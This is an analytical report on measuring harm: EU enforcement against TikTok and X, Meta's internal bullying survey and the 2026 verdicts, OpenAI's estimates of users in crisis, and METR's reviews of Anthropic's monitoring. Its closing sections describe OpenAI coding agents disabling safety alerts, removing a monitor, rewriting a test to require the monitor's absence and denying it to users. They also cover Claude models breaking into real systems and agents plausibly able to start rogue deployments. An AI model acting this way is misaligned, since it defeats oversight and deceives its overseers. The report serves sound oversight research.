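In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok because the company had launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, without first submitting a risk assessment. EEAS's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* reports that TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later withdrew them permanently. The duty to write a report may have worked best in this case, because the Commission did not have to prove that the app had harmed anyone.

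In other cases the Commission collected its own evidence. In May 2025 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's advertisement repository broke the Digital Services Act. A company can respond to such a finding before any final decision. Lacourt (2025), in *European Commission preliminarily findings*, reports that officials had analysed internal documents, tested TikTok's tools and interviewed experts. TikTok avoided a fine on this point by making binding commitments in December 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, TikTok had between 2 and 12 months to carry them out.

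On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over deceptive design, the advertisement repository and researchers' access to public data (JD Supra, *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA*). FTI had warned that X's controls against deceptive design were inadequate, but it had found the repository largely compliant. Auditors who fear that the Commission will contradict them can therefore cite the repository finding. Albert notes that the Commission bases its fines on its own legal findings, and that the fine did not settle its investigation into X's handling of systemic risks.

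In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. As part of its case, it said TikTok had not adequately assessed how the design could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing, according to Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026). According to the American court documents, TikTok's internal studies had found that 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15, and 25 per cent of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. A risk report that omits such figures can become evidence against the company if the regulator can learn about them another way.

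The Commission is less sceptical when it surveys the whole industry. Each year, the Commission and national regulators publish an overview of systemic risks, based partly on the platforms' own risk reports and audits. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* reports that the first overview described the platforms' management of those risks as generally effective. This was generous, because few platforms had published evidence that their measures worked. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the overview for being largely a descriptive compilation.

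### Data for researchers

Researchers can use Article 40 to look for what the risk reports leave out. A national regulator (Ireland's, for TikTok and X) can approve a researcher's request for internal data needed to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. If the platform does not have the data, or if releasing them would create security problems, it has 15 days to ask for changes and must suggest an alternative.

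The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025, so the first two rounds of audits could not show how platforms would respond. FTI found that X had received no such request by August 2024, and BDO reported none by June 2025, so both auditors could examine only X's written procedures.

Researchers have had more experience with a separate part of Article 40, which covers data that are already public, such as posts and view counts. X's fine was partly for obstructing access to these data. In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, calling their application procedures "burdensome". According to *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA*, the Commission said researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data, which made it harder to study whether minors were seeing harmful content.

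## Company records as evidence in court: Meta's harm surveys and ChatGPT's message flags

American courts can make a company hand over internal research that it would never put in a risk report. Before a trial, in a stage called discovery, each side must give the other relevant documents and data. TikTok's screen-time tests became public this way, and so did much more research by Meta. Families suing OpenAI rely on a different kind of record, the scores that software gives to the messages people type into ChatGPT.

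### The figure Meta publishes

Meta's main public measure of harmful content on Facebook and Instagram is prevalence, the share of content views that went to posts that broke its rules. Meta estimates it by sampling views, having reviewers label the posts, and scaling up the result. The sample can include posts that nobody reported and no software flagged, so prevalence largely avoids the selective labels problem. It also weights posts by how often they were viewed. Both features help a manager who wants to know how much the moderation system misses.

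However, prevalence leaves out private messages, and it also leaves out bullying that a reviewer can't recognise without further information, such as a report from the target. The same insult can be a joke between friends or an attack by a stranger, and a reviewer who sees only the post often can't tell which. With these exclusions, bullying made up 0.05 to 0.06 per cent of views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021, or 5 to 6 views in every 10,000, according to two Meta executives, Davis and Bhattacharyya (2021), in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*.

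The accountancy firm EY examined Meta's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). Like Guidehouse's review of the housing advertisements, EY's examination did not settle whether Meta's method was the right one. The figures also depend on the people who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributed a measured rise in bullying on Facebook largely to better training and procedures for these reviewers.

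### What users told Meta

Arturo Bejar led user safety work at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He wanted the company to set targets for reducing the harm that users reported, but he told Tansa in *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* that such goals disappeared when senior executives reviewed them. He decided he needed better data to persuade the executives.

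The result was the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey, which Meta ran in June and July 2021. It went to almost 240,000 Instagram users, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. According to Meta's internal slides from 2021, which later became a court exhibit (Meta, 2024), researchers picked a random sample of users and asked each one about 5 problems drawn at random from a list of 22. For each problem, users could answer that it had happened in the last 7 days, had happened earlier, or had not happened.

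| | Published prevalence of bullying | Internal survey on bullying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Views of content | Users |
| Period | July to September 2021 | The 7 days before each user answered |
| Who decided what counted | Meta's reviewers, applying Meta's rules | The user |
| Private messages | Left out | Included |
| Result for Instagram | 0.05 to 0.06% of views | 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls aged 13 to 15 said they had been a target |

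The survey also asked users whether they had seen somebody else bullied in the previous week. Of those aged 22 to 26, 31.1 per cent said they had, compared with 10.6 per cent of those aged 45 and over.

### How both figures can be right

Suppose that prevalence, the share of views that are of rule-breaking posts, is 0.1 per cent and that each user sees 1,000 posts a week, so the average user sees one violating post a week. If every view carries the same risk, the chance of seeing none is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so about 63 per cent of users see at least one. But if all the violating views fall on a tenth of users, those users see an average of ten each and the other 90 per cent see none. Prevalence is the same in both cases, so it does not measure how many people a problem reaches or how badly it affects them.

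The two measures also cover different things. Users could count being "disrespected" or left out as bullying, which would often not break Meta's rules. When Bejar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, a commenter told her to get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her, but Bejar thought it was far from violating any policy. For sexual harassment, the most important difference is that prevalence does not cover private messages. Of the users who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6 per cent said that at least some of them came through private messages.

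In the survey's best-known result, Meta's researchers found that 51.6 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one problem in the past week. This figure underestimates how many had experienced any of the 22 problems, because each person answered questions about only 5. It also overstates harm, because the list included seeing too many advertisements and having the app crash.

### From a slide deck to the courtroom

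Meta's research first reached the public through Frances Haugen, a former employee who gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal in 2021. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* quotes a 2019 presentation that said, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A later slide reported more narrowly that 32 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Meta objected at the time that most girls with this problem said Instagram had helped or made no difference.

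On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Bejar emailed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the gap between Meta's prevalence figures and its survey results. He estimated that users reported only 1 per cent of their bad experiences, and that Meta removed the content in 2 per cent of those reports. On these figures, 10,000 bad experiences would lead to 2 removals, although some bad experiences, such as an app crash, would not call for removing content.

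Bejar made the email and the survey documents public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In his notes to *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, Bejar (2023) warned that some of the email's figures were unadjusted. He had told Zuckerberg that 21.8 per cent of 13-to-15-year-olds had been bullied in the past week, but this was a percentage of those who had reported at least one problem. Since 54.1 per cent of the age group had done so, the share of all 13-to-15-year-olds was roughly 0.218 × 0.541, or 12 per cent, which is consistent with the separate figures for boys and girls. A journalist who had only the email would have reported nearly double that rate.

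New Mexico and a large group of other states sued Meta in 2023, and the survey slides appeared among the exhibits in New Mexico's case in January 2024. In a filing quoted by MLex, the states' lawyers argued that Meta had promoted one type of metric "while suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view". They did not need to prove that the prevalence figures were false to make this argument. They said they were claiming only that Meta's public statements were misleading without the research, not that there was a general duty to publish it.

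Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), published in the same month as Bejar's email, may contain one such statement. Meta wrote that it shared prevalence externally because it used the same metric to measure its work internally. This was true but incomplete, because Meta also ran regular surveys of what users experienced and did not share them.

### Meta's answer

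Meta's spokesman said the survey covered Instagram users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. Both points are fair, since the question in the slides gives no definition and a worldwide average may not describe American teenagers. People who had recently had bad experiences may also have been more likely to answer. But these problems would explain only part of the difference between the survey result and a prevalence of 0.05 per cent, and Meta could have asked a more precise question if it thought this one was too vague.

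Meta also said it had used such surveys to develop features, including warnings to people about to post a hurtful comment. Davis and Bhattacharyya reported that Instagram users edited or deleted the comment about half the time after a warning. This is some evidence that Meta acted on the problem, although an edited comment can still be hurtful.

Whether Instagram causes harm is harder to establish. The survey compared users who had received the changes Instagram's community teams made in the first half of 2021 with a holdout group who had not. Users with the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less difficulty posting, but more worry about their data. Because both groups used Instagram, the comparison cannot show whether Instagram itself made anybody depressed.

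### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

This limit mattered less in New Mexico, where the state accused Meta of misleading the public about known dangers. On 24 March 2026, a jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly exploited children's inexperience. According to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026), the jurors counted thousands of violations and set a $375 million penalty. They had seen both Meta's internal correspondence and evidence from state investigators who had posed as children online, so the verdict does not show how much weight they gave any survey. Meta's lawyers argued that the company discloses the risks and admits that some harmful material gets through.

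A young woman in Los Angeles had to persuade a jury that social media had contributed to her own depression and anxiety. The jury found Meta and Google negligent on 25 March and awarded her $6 million, 70 per cent of it owed by Meta, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Internal documents helped show what the companies knew, but surveys of other users could not establish what had happened to her. Meta said that teenage mental health cannot be linked to a single app. It appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

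New Mexico's case then went to a judge, who ordered Meta in August to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services. The Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that Meta must also improve its software for estimating users' ages and report on its progress twice a year. A federal children's privacy law prevented the judge from ordering age checks that would require children under 13 to submit personal data. Meta said it would appeal.

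The other states' federal trial opened on 18 August and ended eight days later in a proposed settlement worth up to $17 billion, so no jury ruled on their argument about the two metrics. Meta denied the allegations. The settlement bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, according to NPR. Tech Policy Press reports that an independent auditor will have access to raw data and internal communications and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, according to IAPP. Researchers there will have to account for possible differences between teenagers who consent and those who don't.

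Individual cases continue to end without a verdict. Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial in October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI published figures on 27 October 2025, two months after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company. It estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

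OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the results considerably. Suppose, for example, that 1,500 in every million users are at risk and that software correctly flags 90 per cent of them. The apparent share of users at risk then depends mostly on how often the software wrongly flags users who are not at risk.

| | If it wrongly flags 0.1% of other users | If it wrongly flags 0.5% |
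| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags per million users | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Mistaken flags per million users | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Apparent share of users at risk | 0.23% | 0.63% |
| Flags that are correct | 57% | 21% |

The ground truth is also uncertain, because the mental health clinicians OpenAI asked to judge whether ChatGPT's answers in such conversations were acceptable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The estimates are based on signs in text rather than diagnoses, so they can't show how many people were ill or whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. Still, OpenAI published them voluntarily, and outsiders had no other way to learn the scale of the problem.

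### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

The teenager in the first lawsuit was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him to keep his plans from his family and gave him information about methods.

Adam's parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring detected the danger. The lawyer and writer Orlins summarises the figures from their complaint in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. The parents say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as he did.

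If the counts are right, they are strong evidence that OpenAI could have recognised the risk in time to act, but weaker evidence that anyone there knew of it. A score above 90 per cent expresses the software's confidence that a message concerns self-harm, and a computer can record it without any employee seeing it. The family filed the complaint before discovery, and OpenAI offers outside developers a tool that gives similar scores, so the counts may not come from OpenAI's own records. A trial would have to establish which scores OpenAI recorded at the time and what its systems did with them.

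The flags are also weak evidence of how unusual Adam's conversations were. To judge whether OpenAI should have intervened at the twentieth flag, for example, a court would want to know how many other users reach 20 flags and what happens to them. Around a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, so a low threshold could overwhelm human reviewers and alert the parents of many teenagers who were writing fiction or helping a friend. This argument against a low threshold is much less persuasive for a user with 23 flags above 90 per cent.

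OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, it blamed his "misuse" of the product and said he had broken its terms of service, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. Orlins adds that OpenAI counted more than 100 times when the chatbot directed him to crisis resources, and that the company said he had got around its safeguards by claiming to be developing a fictional character.

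OpenAI accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and gave the court fuller logs under seal. The seal protects the dead teenager's privacy, but it also prevents the public from checking either side's published excerpts against the fuller logs.

Seven more suits followed in California that November, four over suicides and three over delusions. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's claims that, 23 days before his death, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI had the technical means to flag the conversation but did not warn them.

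### Twenty million conversations

The Raine family wants the court to examine their own son's conversations. In a separate case, the New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright. They asked for the conversations of users who have no part in the lawsuit, to see how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles.

In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. The order to keep new chats ended that September. In November the judge told OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details. OpenAI had proposed the sample size, but then wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent had nothing to do with the case. A district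 judge upheld the November order in January 2026.

The publishers had a good reason to refuse a filtered sample. If OpenAI chose the conversations, nobody could calculate how often ChatGPT copies an article, and that rate could help either side's case. But removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if its author describes a rare illness or a dispute with a named employer. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, 20 million conversations would include at least 10,000 such messages, written by people who have no part in the copyright dispute.

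A protective order restricts who may read the sample and what they may do with it. This reduces the risk of a leak, but the users did not consent, and most will never know whether their chats were included. A neutral expert could instead have run the publishers' searches on OpenAI's computers and released only the counts. That would have protected users better but made it harder for the publishers to notice anything they had not thought to search for.

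### Reasons to stop measuring

On the states' theory, Meta could have avoided the conflict between its two metrics by publishing both or by making weaker claims about what prevalence showed. Not running the survey would have been cheaper and would also have worked, because a plaintiff can't find a survey that a company never ran.

There is some evidence that companies respond this way. Bejar understood that Meta had eliminated about half of the Facebook research team doing this kind of work in 2023. Meta was laying off thousands of other employees that year, so the cut may have had little to do with lawsuits. An October 2025 ruling in Washington, DC is more direct evidence. Judge Yvonne Williams decided that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold documents in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers. Meta said these were routine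 discussions and that it had not destroyed any research.

Fear of litigation can't explain every decision to end internal research into harm. KOAA describes a plaintiffs' brief, partly unsealed in November 2025, that accuses Meta of hiding known dangers from families and Congress. The brief also alleges that Meta found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that it then ended the project. Meta says the study's method was flawed. The alleged finding came a year before Haugen's disclosures, when Meta had less reason to expect its research to end up in court.

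A company that doesn't research harms also takes a legal risk, because a negligence claim can succeed if the company should have known about a danger. A jury may also think badly of a company that chose not to investigate. But a lack of research is much harder to present to a jury than a slide stating that Instagram makes girls feel worse.

One way to change the incentive is to protect voluntary tests from disclosure. American credit law already does this for lenders. If a lender sends people posing as applicants to its branches to test for discrimination, it can keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs, as long as it corrects any likely violation the test finds. The protection does not cover ordinary loan files or analyses of them. A similar rule for platforms might encourage more surveys like BEEF, but it would also have kept BEEF out of court. Users would be better off only if companies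 fixed the problems they found, and outsiders would have trouble checking that without seeing the results.

Lawmakers could instead make measurement compulsory, so that a company gains nothing by avoiding it. Bejar has argued for requiring platforms to track harm as users experience it and to let outsiders see the figures. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments but leaves platforms to choose most of the numbers. A 2025 California law on companion chatbots more specifically requires operators to report, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count will be as hard to interpret as TikTok's number of removed videos. If every large platform had to ask a random sample of its users the same fixed survey questions, the results would be easier to interpret, and the company that asked first would not be singled out.

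Stronger whistleblower protection would help expose research that companies keep to themselves. Haugen took her documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose whistleblower rules protect people who report possible violations of securities law, such as misleading investors. An employee who knows only that a product is hurting its users may have no such protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would cover reports of AI-related dangers to public safety and health, but it would not make companies run surveys that look for harm.

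## AI developers' monitoring of their own agents and the outsiders who review it

OpenAI monitors its own software agents as well as its users' chats. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The leading AI developers now give agents much of their programming and research, so these companies are deployers too. They have no patients or claimants who might notice a mistake and complain, as a hospital or benefits office does, so outsiders learn about these agents almost entirely from the developers.

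IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in an October 2026 securities filing that its models could compromise safety research, introduce weaknesses into its systems or the training of later models, or operate outside its controls. Developers call it misalignment when a model acts against their intentions.

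### What a developer records about its agents

When an agent works on a task, the software saves a transcript of the agent's instructions, the commands it ran, the results, and usually the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. There are far too many transcripts for staff to read, so a second AI model scores them and passes the worrying ones to a person. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates this kind of monitoring from measures that can block an action, such as reviews of proposed code changes and sandboxes (computing environments closed off from other systems).

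Monitoring coverage can mean the share of transcripts that a developer records, the share it reviews automatically or the share its staff read. Suppose a developer saves all of the million transcripts its agents produce each day. Its monitor scores 900,000 of them and flags 900, and staff read the 90 with the highest scores. Coverage is then 100 per cent for recording, 90 per cent for automatic review and 0.009 per cent for human review. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

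These results reach outsiders mainly through risk reports, in which a developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the Claude models then in use, as practice for obligations that Anthropic's voluntary safety policy might later impose. The policy now calls for a risk report every three to six months. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time and promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive external review.

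To cause a catastrophe, a model would need the ability to do it, an inclination to try, and a way past the safeguards. Monitoring provides evidence about the last two. If millions of transcripts contain few signs of misbehaviour, the model is probably not inclined to misbehave, and if the monitor does well in tests, staff would probably catch a model that tried. Both inferences depend on the monitor's recall, which is the share of bad transcripts it flags. As with the lender's unflagged applications, nobody knows how many bad transcripts the monitor missed.

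### The first three reviews

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critical review by its own staff, and sample data from its misalignment tests. METR also interviewed employees and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Among other things, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the work behind it. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

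Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had redacted from its own report, mostly details of how it trains its models. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions reasonable. Only one set of redactions, about how much more computing had gone into the newer models, mattered to its conclusions. The comparison was useful because readers can't normally tell whether a redacted passage is trivial.

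METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was to Anthropic's argument about the chain of thought, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on a harmful goal without ever writing it down, so a monitor that reads the written reasoning would find nothing wrong. METR's draft review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. By publication, Anthropic had revised its report, and METR listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. The public therefore saw Anthropic's improved argument but learned little about the original.

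In 2026 METR began to publish separate reviews of the original and revised versions, and recommended the reviews of the originals. In March, METR (2026) examined an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

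The review in May, which was harsher, covered Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all given the same answer, as many as 17 per cent of their colleagues might have disagreed. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and noted that earlier research had found such surveys poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in such a small sample.

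METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. Without better access, an outside reviewer can do little more than show that a company's evidence is inadequate and look elsewhere for evidence of whether the company is right.

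### Four companies in one report

METR also tried assessing several developers together. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and described how they used and monitored their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one.

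METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The finding is consistent with METR's agreement in March that catastrophe was very unlikely, because a small rogue deployment that staff can shut down would be far less serious than a catastrophe.

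The companies could not approve or veto the public report, but they could influence it in other ways. A company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR disclosed all of this and said it stood by its conclusions.

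Outside researchers have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI to test how well the monitoring would withstand a hostile agent. They found weaknesses at both companies, according to METR (2026) and Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

### The October 2026 review

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of which altered a conclusion.

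METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A low risk estimate that depends on a model's limited capabilities offers little lasting reassurance, because those capabilities will grow as models improve. Suppose analysts give a model a 1 per cent chance of having harmful aims, a 5 per cent chance of being capable enough to act on them, and a 50 per cent chance of getting past the monitoring if it tries. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 4,000. If the next model has an 80 per cent chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1 in 250,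 even though the monitoring is no worse. To bring the risk back to 1 in 4,000, the developer would have to cut the chance of getting past the monitoring from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. This would be harder in practice, since a more capable model would probably also be better at evading monitors.

Anthropic's internal report contained examples withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable a year earlier, so outsiders can't assume that a company's redactions will stay harmless. METR could warn readers about the difference, but readers still couldn't see the examples and judge for themselves how bad they were.

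### Twice the speed, with most of the best evidence removed

If limited capabilities are the main protection, how fast they improve is very important. METR investigated this from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. Employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because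 one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Anthropic had publicly reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR, which had access to newer unreleased models, calculated 1.9 when it included them, a difference well within the margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at the released models could reasonably have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. METR's figure also has weaknesses, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

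Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give competitors a roadmap and increase the risks that worried METR (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The argument is plausible, because a method for speeding up AI research is useful to anyone who reads it. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its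 judgement more than was ideal.

| METR publication | What a company could do to the text | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Remove or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw silently; no veto over the report | Some companies had supporting details removed |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
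| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic's veto power was a poor predictor of how much the public learned. Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not change it, and it removed much more from the November assessment, over which it had less power. The October reviewers had seen only a finished report. For the November assessment, METR's staff had spent 11 weeks collecting material that Anthropic did not want its competitors to have. Giving a reviewer more access can therefore lead to more redaction in what the public sees.

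METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the assessment, thought Anthropic had now crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

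### Filters that were off and transcripts that nobody read

Reviewers usually start from what a developer's monitoring has found, so they can easily miss places where it was not running. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. It disclosed in its August 2026 report that these classifiers had not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. There were 133 million such chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

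*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its filtering of chats, and then had to revise an earlier risk rating for the worse. Such a gap is easy to overlook because a manager who looks only at the number of blocked requests can't distinguish a filter that isn't running from one that finds nothing wrong. Comparing the number of chats with the number of times the filter ran would reveal the gap on the first day, but somebody has to decide to count both. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report also describes a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

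In other cases, records existed but nobody had looked at them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, and on 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems three times. A partner that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, while the instructions told the models they were in a simulation.

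Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search by an AI agent had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months. METR's involvement helped to uncover it before METR had received the files.

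Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 per cent, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is much better evidence than the first search, but it leaves some doubt. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the method's recall, because a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. A random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would not help much, since finding nothing in 3,000 of them would still be compatible with about 472,000 bad ones. Another problem is that Claude was checking the work of Claude models, and Anthropic wrote in its securities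 filing that AI systems assessing other models had themselves misbehaved.

### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI publishes individual cases in which its agents misbehaved, and Fortune had counted 19 of them by mid-October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two more cases, which show how a monitor can work correctly without informing anyone.

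In the first case, a researcher told an agent not to post messages in the company's chat system while it gathered material there. The agent at first correctly concluded that this rule did not apply to automatic safety alerts. It then reversed this conclusion and had a subordinate agent empty the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor continued to record its findings, but no alert reached a human. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

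In the second case, an agent removed the monitor while copying some software, and replaced a test that required monitoring to be present with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied it. Because this answer was false, the code and the transcript were essential for finding out what the agent had done.

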